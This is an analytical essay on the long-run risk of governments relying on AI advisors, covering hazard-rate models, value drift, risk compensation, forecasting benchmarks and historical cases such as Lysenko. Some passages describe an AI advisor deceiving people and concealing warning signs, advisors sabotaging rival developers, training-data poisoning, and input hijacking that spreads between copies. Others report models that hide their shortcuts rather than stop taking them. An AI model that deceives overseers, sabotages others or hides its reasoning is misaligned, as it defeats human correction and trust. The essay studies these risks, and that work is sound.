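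AI systems could preserve more than a written constitution can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a new technology, but an institution could store a whole AI mind and start it up whenever it needed an interpretation. The system would not age, and the institution would avoid the change of leader that has often altered human regimes. (The effect of ageing may be smaller than it sounds. Forethought cites an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without it.)

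All this would preserve a bad advisor as well as a good one. Formation Research, a group that studies the danger of lasting bad outcomes, accepts the argument about error correction and worries about this effect. It contrasts computer systems with North Korea, where each new leader brought some variation despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. Its suggestions include building advisors and other powerful systems to restart regularly, or to wear out and stop working. In terms of the models above, error correction is a reason to expect a constant rate. It supports the model of an advisor that is good or bad from the start better than it supports a steady decline.

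Even the constant rate is uncertain. Forethought acknowledges that error correction protects a program against damage but not against changes that arise when it runs correctly. A useful advisor has to learn about the world. If its values are spread through its knowledge and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning something new might alter them. The meaning of a goal can also shift when the ideas behind it change. For example, an advisor told to protect democracy would have to decide what that requires in a society of digital minds.

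Forethought proposes several defences. An institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a version it had tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start up many copies of the original, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed. Less informed copies could supervise the ones that had learned more. A majority vote would remove random drift but would not help if the same new argument misled every copy. An institution that feared such arguments could forbid its systems to consider them, and in the extreme case could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

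Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and surviving outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems can be aligned and kept from drifting. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift if it wanted to. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by not changing at all.

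They also describe how stability could grow. An institution might first invest enough to stay stable for a few decades, and use that time to learn how to last a few hundred years. If each round of learning doubled its expected lifetime, its hazard rate would halve each time, much as *a* does in the example with a 90 per cent chance of success. But their strongest cases involve an institution with enough economic and military power to suppress every rival. An advisor protected by such an institution might hardly ever fail through attack or drift, but if it had been untrustworthy from the beginning, nobody could remove it.

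### New models, new questions and flare-ups

Freezing an advisor would make *e* fall as the world changed, because the advisor could not warn anyone about a new way to make viruses if it knew nothing of it. If *e* fell from 99 to 95 per cent while *b* stayed at 20, the old dangers would contribute 1 point per century instead of 0.2. A society that halted technology to avoid this would give up much of what it hoped to gain by surviving, and Forethought notes that it might also fail to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

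The alternative is to keep replacing the advisor with a better one. Each replacement is a step risk, and a step risk repeated indefinitely amounts to a state risk. Suppose each new model has a 0.5 per cent chance of being disastrously wrong. Then *a* is about 5 per cent per century if the society replaces its advisor every ten years, and about 39 per cent if it does so every year. To keep *a* at 0.01 per cent with yearly replacements, the society would need models with no more than about a one in a million chance each of being disastrously wrong.

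The chance of disaster could fall from one model to the next, since good advisors might help to build better successors and the society would learn from experience. If models were replaced every year, then for *a* to start at 5 per cent and halve every century, the chance of disaster from each new model would have to be about one in 2,000 in the first century and about one in two million a thousand years later. This is possible, but the improvement would have to continue while the models became more capable and the questions less familiar.

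Thorstad has described another way a decline in existential risk could fail to last. The risk might drop by a factor of 10,000 within two centuries and stay low for a while, but occasionally return to today's level or higher, perhaps because of a new destructive technology or another reckless leader. The risk from AI advisors might rise again after a war between the states that run them, a change to a new kind of AI, or a question so unlike earlier ones that old tests of the advisor no longer apply.

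Rare flare-ups can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that *a* is 0.01 per cent in an ordinary century, but 5 per cent in one century out of every 20. Without the flare-ups, a civilisation would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries and would last 10,000 centuries on average. With them, the chance falls to about 77 per cent and the average to just under 400 centuries. Someone who extrapolated from accurate measurements of the 19 quiet centuries would overestimate the civilisation's average survival time by a factor of more than 25.

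An uneven rate of this kind seems more plausible than a steady halving for the next few centuries, because AI systems and the problems people bring to them are still changing quickly. Ord suggests that this might not last, because there may be a limited stock of new dangers for humanity to create. If technology eventually reaches a ceiling, later centuries will bring no new ones. Advisors would then face fewer unfamiliar questions and need replacing less often, and *a* could fall in the way a lasting end to the perils requires. But nobody knows whether there is such a ceiling, or how many centuries of dependence would come before it.

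## Whether gathering risk into alignment makes it easier to reduce

If AI advice removed most other dangers, the advisor's own failure would be the main one left. That could be an advantage, because people now divide money and talent among efforts to prevent harm from engineered viruses, nuclear weapons, asteroids and other threats, and they could instead put all of it into making advisors trustworthy. If they succeeded, the advisors would help with every other danger.

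Suppose a civilisation faces ten independent dangers this century, each with a 2 per cent chance of destroying it. The chance that at least one does is 18.3 per cent, and a research programme that halves one of these risks lowers the total only to 17.5 per cent. Now suppose that AI advisors remove all ten dangers but have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe themselves. A programme that halves this risk lowers the total to 5 per cent, a reduction about six times as large.

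Part of that difference comes from assuming that the advisors lower the total to begin with. To isolate the effect of concentration, we can assume that the advisors' risk is also 18.3 per cent. Halving it leaves 9.1 per cent. People would have to halve all ten separate dangers to get nearly as far, which would leave 9.6 per cent. Concentration therefore makes the total easier to reduce if halving the one large danger is easier than halving ten small ones.

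### Which technology comes first

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field) is possible, he expected people to build it eventually and so have to face its risks. If advanced nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the weapons it made possible and then superintelligence too. If superintelligence came first and was friendly, it could help them avoid the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that total risk seemed lowest if people developed superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

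*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates, which put the risk of catastrophe this century at 10 per cent from AI and about 8 per cent from engineered pandemics and other new technology. A civilisation that faced both would have about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent if AI came first and an aligned AI then removed the other risks.

But hurrying AI leaves less time to align it. By the same paper's guess, each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If so, bringing AI forward by more than about seven years would cancel the whole gain. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change hardly affect the comparison, because together they add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. People could instead slow down the other dangerous technologies so that AI still arrives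 first, but that would require wide agreement.

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in his 2026 paper, which considers only the interests of people already alive. Under many assumptions, the paper favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. How long to wait depends on how tractable alignment is. A short delay is enough if safety research is very fast, while waiting achieves little if it is very slow. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

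### The basin of good deference

The case for concentration is stronger if one success leads to others. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that a friendly superintelligence with a clear top goal would stay friendly, because it would not choose to change what it wants. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt hopes that AI systems will improve as well as stay stable. He calls a system part of a "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects without causing a catastrophe in the process. The first generation would not have to be perfect, only good enough to start this improvement.

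The conditions are demanding. The systems must not be secretly plotting against people, and they must remain corrigible, meaning they accept correction from the humans or institutions in charge. They must do good work on open-ended questions whose answers nobody can check. They must also stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while they reflect, learn about their situation and influence one another. Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is judgment and safety research as good as those of top human experts, but he says nobody really knows what would be enough.

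They would also need enough time. Greenblatt compares the effort of keeping each new level of capability inside the basin with the effort of reaching that level, and calls the ratio a tax. If the next level takes six months to reach and the tax is 50 per cent, a careful developer needs nine months, and a rival that skips the extra work will overtake it unless the careful developer is more than three months ahead. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or exceed 1,000 per cent, but he expects it to become small eventually. He thinks the advisors could gain time by negotiating with rivals, sabotaging them or sharing safety methods with them.

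His estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of success assumes a good start. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AI systems on many tasks, but not on making later deference safe. They would have to solve alignment again for each generation of AI systems, and the risk from the advisor would not fall by itself.

### One hard problem or many easier ones

Alignment might be harder than all the other problems combined. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several reasons to doubt that it will succeed, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Preventing a pandemic is also difficult, but people know many of the steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines.

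Advisor risk can be a good deal harder to reduce than a small danger and still be the better target. In the example with a 10 per cent advisor risk, a programme with a one-in-five chance of halving that risk removes one percentage point on average, slightly more than a programme certain to halve one of the ten small dangers. If the chance of success were one in ten, the small danger would be the better target.

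A more serious doubt is whether extra money would produce much progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, the companies devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from another group's scenario. If all three devoted 25 per cent and kept racing, the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent. If they all followed a common rule that extended the period to 69 months, it would fall to 4.1 per cent.

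The model gives this result because it assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs only time, while the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. In the model, five times the computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and different assumptions would make spending more effective. But people who argue for concentration usually imagine moving resources from other dangers to alignment. If learning depends mainly on time, those resources would achieve much less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

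### Recovery and attack

People survive most disasters and learn from them. A small outbreak can reveal how badly a country would handle a large one, and a false alarm can lead two nuclear powers to install a hotline. But if everyone follows the same AI advisor, its first failure might leave no chance to learn from it, and if the advisor was deceiving people, it would try to hide any warning signs.

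Supporters of concentration can reply that AI systems fail constantly in ways people survive. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days and learned that its tests had not measured flattery. Such lessons help only if later systems fail in similar ways, and a system that has learned to conceal its faults may fail differently. This is one reason Greenblatt would defer only to systems slightly more capable than the task requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less able to take power, so people would have a better chance of recovering from misplaced trust, although he does not put much hope in recovery.

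Concentrating risk also gives enemies an obvious target. A state that wanted to cripple a rival dependent on AI advisors could attack the advisors instead of choosing between power stations, laboratories and ministries. Greenblatt's argument for deference mostly sets attackers aside, but he lists several possible attacks. Attackers could tamper with the training data, or wait until testing is over and then feed the system inputs that take control of it. He adds that such a hijacking could spread from one copy to another.

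Defenders also know where to expect the attack. If there are ten separate systems, an attacker who needs only one success can look for the weakest, but a government with one critical system can spend its whole security budget there. This helps more against threats that good security can stop, such as theft of the model, than against an insider who already has access. Capturing the advisor also becomes more valuable as its influence grows.

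### Climbing higher

Success could also lead people to take greater risks. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), compare AI development to the ascent of a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she fell, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

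Their argument has four premises. An AI safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure to a time when AI is more powerful. And nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide safety measures.

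An optimist can deny the first premise by claiming that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets steadily harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They add that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could be catastrophic, and a later lapse would involve a more powerful system. They make similar points against relying on measures that limit the damage, and they doubt that learning from failure would help much, since the same reasoning would apply the next time AI grew more powerful.

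The premise that failure is certain remains doubtful. If the advisor's hazard rate fell quickly enough, as in the models of lasting dependence, the chance of it ever failing could stay near 10 per cent, and its help would be worth having.

The second premise is also weaker when the harm is extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that, if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. Above that height, postponing the fall makes it no worse and gives people time to prevent it. They reply that AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as enslave and torture people. This is possible, but relying on it narrows the argument considerably. Some safety measures, such as a pause in development, also differ from chalk because they keep the climber at the same height.

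The comparison fits AI advice best where each success leads people to entrust the advisor with decisions in which failure would do more harm. For example, a government whose advisor has reviewed laboratories well for ten years may let it assess warnings of a nuclear attack.

### When safety research invites more risk

The same effect can appear in models where nobody is doomed. Bostrom summarises one by Binder, in which people choose when to launch superintelligence. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves them exposed to other dangers. If those dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts the launch risk by about a tenth each year, humanity does best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Another year of research would then remove only about 0.1 percentage points of that risk, no more than the other dangers would add.

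A government that feared losing a war might put the danger to the things it cares about at 1 per cent a year. By the same calculation, it would launch once the risk of launching fell to about 9 per cent. If the risk is now 12 per cent and somebody publishes a technique that lowers it to 8 per cent, the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited nearly three years and launched at 9 per cent, so on these figures the technique helped slightly. But if other countries would have used those years to agree on a common limit of 1 per cent, the technique did a great deal of harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

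Economists call it risk compensation when people use a safer thing more dangerously. The essay *notes on risk compensation* shows that this can more than cancel the benefit of the added safety. In its basic model, a laboratory chooses how capable an AI system it will deploy, and doubling the safety effort lets it deploy twice the capability at the same risk. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety effort. The laboratory chooses the capability that maximizes this chance multiplied by the value it places on surviving.

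In the table, a catastrophe is worth 0, life without AI is worth 1, and each unit of capability adds 1. With these values, the laboratory chooses C = S − 1. The last column shows the result if a regulator forbids capability above 1.

| Safety effort | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
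| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

With little safety research, the laboratory considers AI too dangerous to deploy. More research makes deployment worthwhile, which lowers the chance of survival. In the essay's example, if aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying had become common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain by flying recklessly.

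Compensation on this scale happens only if people are holding back because of the danger. One reader of the essay doubted that AI companies are, and its author largely agreed, but expected them to hold back if a system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, has a similar condition. When competitors are refraining from using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces risk less than it should, or increases it. Governments that take AI advice on budgets but keep decisions about war to themselves are holding back in this way, so a more trustworthy advisor could lead them to take its advice on war too.

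### Alignment progress by late 2026

Some measured failures have become much rarer. On the MASK benchmark of honesty, the most honest of the prominent models first tested lied about 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. The figures come from different testers, but a drop this large would be hard to explain if alignment research achieved nothing.

Other results are less encouraging. The later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and was among the best at controlling what its reasoning shows. In Google's small training run, a penalty led a model to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

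Developers can evidently reduce a failure when they can measure it. The results are much weaker evidence about failures that no test detects, and the measurements themselves could become less reliable as models get better at concealing their reasoning. Halving the rate at which a model lies in tests may therefore reduce the chance that it causes a catastrophe by much less than half. The number of failures also depends on how often the advisor is used. If the chance of failure in each grave decision halves but governments consult the advisor on four times as many, they should expect twice as many failures.

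### A limit on exposure

Gathering risk into alignment is most likely to help if people set a limit on exposure before the safety research succeeds. In the table, once the laboratory has reached the limit, extra safety effort raises the chance of survival instead of lowering it. For an advisor, the limit might be a list of decisions it may not influence until it has passed tests chosen in advance. This would stop people from relying more on the advisor each time its alignment improved, though it would not make alignment easier.

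The limit has to apply to rivals too. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. People seem to respond to their position in a race as well as to its dangers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player experiment in which falling behind led to unsafe development. A government that kept its advisor away from military decisions might abandon the rule if its rival seemed to be winning with its own advisor's help.

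Such limits would also give alignment research more time, which Gan's model suggests would help more than extra money. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

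## AI advice compared with human expert institutions

A government that excludes its AI advisor from some decisions has to rely on human advisors for them, and they fail too. Societies already depend on advisors they cannot check. A prime minister cannot check a virologist's model of an epidemic, but no modern state could manage for long without virologists, engineers and economists. Defenders of AI advice therefore argue that critics are wrong to compare AI with a perfect advisor, which nobody has ever had, and should compare it with the people who advise governments now.

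This reply fits the hazard-rate model, because the risk without AI advice, *b*, already includes the catastrophes that human experts would fail to foresee or would help cause. Finnveden argues in an essay for Forethought that people today judge considerably worse than they could with the evidence and talent they have. If he is right, an AI advisor could have serious faults and still be an improvement.

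### How well human experts predict

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected political and economic predictions and compared them with what happened. His results, published in 2005, showed that specialists did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later found a small group of people, the superforecasters, who did much better. But hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

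Economists have more data than most political analysts, but they are bad at predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted each year in which a country's output fell as a recession, for a total of 153. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only 5 of them. By October of the recession year it predicted 118, but it still predicted growth in the other 35.

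Someone who knew nothing about economics and never predicted a recession would have been right about the direction of growth in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases in the sample, because output usually grows. The economists' April forecasts were right in 1,150. An and colleagues consider whether forecasters miss recessions because they lack information or because they lack incentives to predict them, since a wrong prediction may hurt their reputation more than a right one helps it. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which to some extent suggests that they lacked information.

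*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks. The tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, gave them incentives to be accurate and to offer reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts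 improved accuracy substantially.

Superforecasters and experts expected too much progress in green technology and too little in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Governments badly need good forecasts about AI, which Ord considers the largest single danger.

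### AI forecasters by late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events. On its index, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 50. When Harford wrote in autumn 2026, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Both superforecasters and the best AI systems therefore scored closer to 50 than to 100.

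The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the leading system works. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, asks several models for forecasts, and has another model examine their reasoning and produce the final answer.

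There is good reason to doubt how much this result means. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes this in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is fair.

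The other doubt concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters tested had done worse than this price and none had clearly beaten it. A program that copied the price would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season and hides the professionals' answers from the machines. On its scale, 0 means that the two teams did equally well. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. By the summer their lead was down to 0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.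 Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, compared with nine in the spring. In August AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports. (De Neufville works with one of the competing AI firms.)

AI forecasters are therefore about as good as the best humans at ordinary questions, and much cheaper. Even when they are slightly worse, combining their forecasts with human ones can improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system was a little less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained useful information that the market price did not reflect.

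Advice usually requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a virus is to escape if a minister opens her laboratory and if she doesn't. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

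Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an advisor says that war is more likely if a country mobilises its army. That might be because mobilising provokes the enemy, or because countries mobilise when war is already coming, and a government deciding whether to mobilise needs to know which. Researchers at the institute can't rerun history, so they are studying the problem in Freeciv, a computer game about running a civilisation, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

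AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. By November 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of this happening before the end of the year.

### Medical diagnosis

In medicine, AI's measured advantage is much larger. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system in the journal *Science*. In the system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and arguing about the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent, according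 to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks because it set a panel of AI agents against individual doctors outside their field, when the real alternative is a hospital with referrals and second opinions. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, points out that hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or to a team, and that no specialists took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. A hospital study is planned. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points is large, and many patients never reach a specialist.

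### COVID-19 with better advisors

Forecasting scores provide little evidence about whether better advice would change what governments do. Carl Shulman tries to answer that question on the 80,000 Hours podcast by describing what trusted AI advisors might have changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

He begins years before the outbreak, when researchers already knew that another pandemic was likely and that coronaviruses were a leading candidate. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage, so he thinks it would have been worth spending hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade to prevent it, for example on sensors and surveillance networks that would have identified the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

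Local officials there may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. Shulman imagines that an honest AI advisor would have told them what was best for the country, and that they could have followed its advice without being blamed. Leaders in Beijing would have had their own advisors, which could have worked out what was happening from newspapers and local reports and warned how much an uncontrolled epidemic might hurt the party.

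In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its COVID-19 test while preventing others from testing. Shulman thinks an AI advisor to the president would have explained how the resulting delay would affect the country and his chances of re-election, and urged him to overrule the agency. It would also have told him to spend perhaps ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, which paid to mass-produce vaccines before they were approved. It could have recommended trials that deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner, and identified each committee and regulation likely to delay those trials.

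Politicians were afraid of paying for a vaccine that turned out not to work. In Shulman's account, public AI advice removes much of that fear. If everyone knows what an honest AI advisor recommends, a politician who follows the advice can cite it if something goes wrong, and one who ignores it looks much worse.

At most of these points, somebody already knew what to do. The advisors would help mainly because officials would believe them and could act on their advice without risking their jobs. That is plausible, but it requires officials at every level to trust the advice and to feel safer following it than questioning it. Under those conditions, they would pass on and follow a wrong recommendation just as easily.

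The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that even a very intelligent advisor cannot know some things until someone does the experiment. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others, and that humanity understands disease and economics better than it did 200 years ago, so a great deal more thought should bring more progress. This shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much. In early 2020, analysis alone could not have established how well an untested vaccine would work. Shulman's advice to buy vaccines early holds despite that uncertainty, because a few months of lockdown cost far more than a wasted order.

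Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice. Shulman answered that leaders could use systems that their allies had built or audited, and could change their own behaviour without first convincing everyone else.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Wiblin pointed out that politics is a contest as well as a search for good policy. During the election campaign, an opposition party could have asked its own AI advisor how to delay the vaccine until after the vote. Shulman expects many people to find this sabotage horrifying, and says it works mainly because voters blame the wrong party. If voters had honest advisors too, they could find out who was responsible. He thinks that if even 5 per cent of voters took this seriously, they could have an enormous effect as swing voters.

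This answer depends on elections. Officials in Wuhan did not have to face swing voters, and their superiors could have decided who had access to an honest advisor. The AI advisors Shulman describes also influence leaders mostly by showing them that the right policy serves their own interests, which may often have been true during COVID-19. But when a leader would gain by concealing an outbreak, an equally accurate forecast would show him that.

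### When the more accurate advisor is more dangerous

The American testing failure did so much harm because one agency could stop everyone else from testing. Laboratories abroad were using their own tests, so the failure was easy to see. Human institutions make many mistakes, but usually some other institution avoids the same mistake.

Suppose a dangerous new virus appears and ten countries must each judge whether it can spread between people. The world can contain the virus if at least three of them raise the alarm in time. Each country's experts have a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. If all ten governments instead ask the same AI system, it has only a 2 per cent chance of missing the danger, but they all get the same answer, so if the system misses it, all ten countries do.

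The table compares the AI system with human experts whose mistakes are independent and with experts who have a small chance of all missing the danger together. In every human case, each country still misses it 20 per cent of the time.

| Source of advice | Countries that miss the danger, on average | Chance that at least eight miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, independent mistakes | 2 in 10 | 0.008% |
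| Human experts, 1% chance of a shared mistake | 2 in 10 | 1% |
| Human experts, 5% chance of a shared mistake | 2 in 10 | 5% |
| One AI system used by all | 0.2 in 10 | 2% |

The AI system makes a tenth as many mistakes as the experts. But if the experts' mistakes are independent, the AI system is about 250 times more likely to cause a total failure. The experts remain the safer choice unless their chance of going wrong together rises above 2 per cent.

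Everyone who relies on a single AI system shares all of its mistakes. Comparing the system's total error rate with the rate at which human experts are all wrong at once would therefore show which arrangement is less likely to fail completely. Forecasting tournaments and diagnostic studies usually measure experts' average accuracy, which doesn't reveal how often they are all wrong at once.

Human experts often make the same mistakes. An and colleagues studied 153 recessions and found that, in April of the year before each one, the average private forecast missed 148 of them and the International Monetary Fund missed 147. The two sets of forecasts were almost identical throughout, so a government that consulted both would have gained very little from the second. One AI system that predicted even a third of recessions could make total failure less likely, even though every government would be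 relying on it. Replacing human experts would be much riskier in fields where they belong to rival schools and disagree constantly.

How quickly an error spreads also matters. Economists were slow to recognise recessions, but they changed their minds gradually. The number of recessions that the average forecast missed fell from 148 to 139 by October of the year before the recession, then to 69 by April of the recession year and 35 by that October. A government that noticed the revisions had some warning. Faulty advice from a widely used AI system could reach every cabinet within an hour. Once someone finds the fault, however, correcting a shared model is quicker than changing the beliefs of thousands of experts, which can take years.

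Opposition parties, journalists and competing laboratories all gain by exposing an official expert's mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier to find. They are less likely to expose a mistake if they consult the same AI system as the government. Harford adds that forecasting exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who simply ask a machine for a probability miss the practice of thinking through possible futures, and may be less likely to notice when the number is odd.

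Governments could keep their experts and use AI as well. Suppose that in the virus example each country raises the alarm if either its experts or the AI system detects the danger. If the experts have a 5 per cent chance of a shared mistake, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's, the chance of total failure falls to about 0.1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because misleading hospital reports could cause both to miss the danger. There would also be more false alarms, and governments would have to act on warnings from the less accurate advisor even when the more accurate one detected nothing. A minister who wants to be right as often as possible would have reason to do this only if she considered a missed pandemic much worse than a false alarm.

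## Earlier societies that relied on one source of knowledge

Human experts can protect a government from a mistaken AI advisor only if they are free to disagree with it. Soviet biologists lost the freedom to dissent in 1948, when the state made one agronomist's theories official doctrine. In other cases, investors relied on a few American rating agencies, British courts relied on the Post Office's accounting software, and the KGB used a computer model to help judge whether the United States might attack.

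### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, became known in the late 1920s for chilling the seeds of winter crops before sowing them in spring, a technique he called vernalization. He claimed this would greatly increase yields. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that leading plant scientists called the technique promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing first. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to adopt it at once.

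Stalin had forced the peasants into collective farms, agriculture was in crisis, and about six million people died after the crop failures of 1932 and 1933. The famine, which Lysenko did not cause, made his promises attractive. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce new crop varieties, and Lysenko offered to do it in two or three. His class background also helped him, because the state wanted to replace the old educated elite. His belief that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives matched Stalin's view.

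By 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious to be practical, and it sometimes did harm by reducing germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences, and in 1938 Lysenko became its president. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov had supported Lysenko's early work. In 1939 Lysenko and an ally complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

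Biologists could criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when the academy held a meeting that Stalin had helped to plan and for which he had reviewed Lysenko's speech. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and eventually all but one did. That autumn 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

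The persecution also corrupted the evidence about whose methods worked. One breeder, Pavel Luk'ianenko, had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the meeting that he had followed Lysenko's school. Anyone who judged the two schools by their harvests would have wrongly credited the wheat to Lysenko's methods.

Lysenko's position weakened after Stalin died in 1953. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including eminent physicists and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end his domination of biology. The physicists were probably safer than the biologists, because the state needed nuclear weapons. For the same reason, the state had earlier dropped a plan to condemn quantum physics and relativity. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency but kept the support of the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev,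 until Khrushchev fell in 1964. Even then, Lysenko's followers went on running agricultural schools, and a tacit ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

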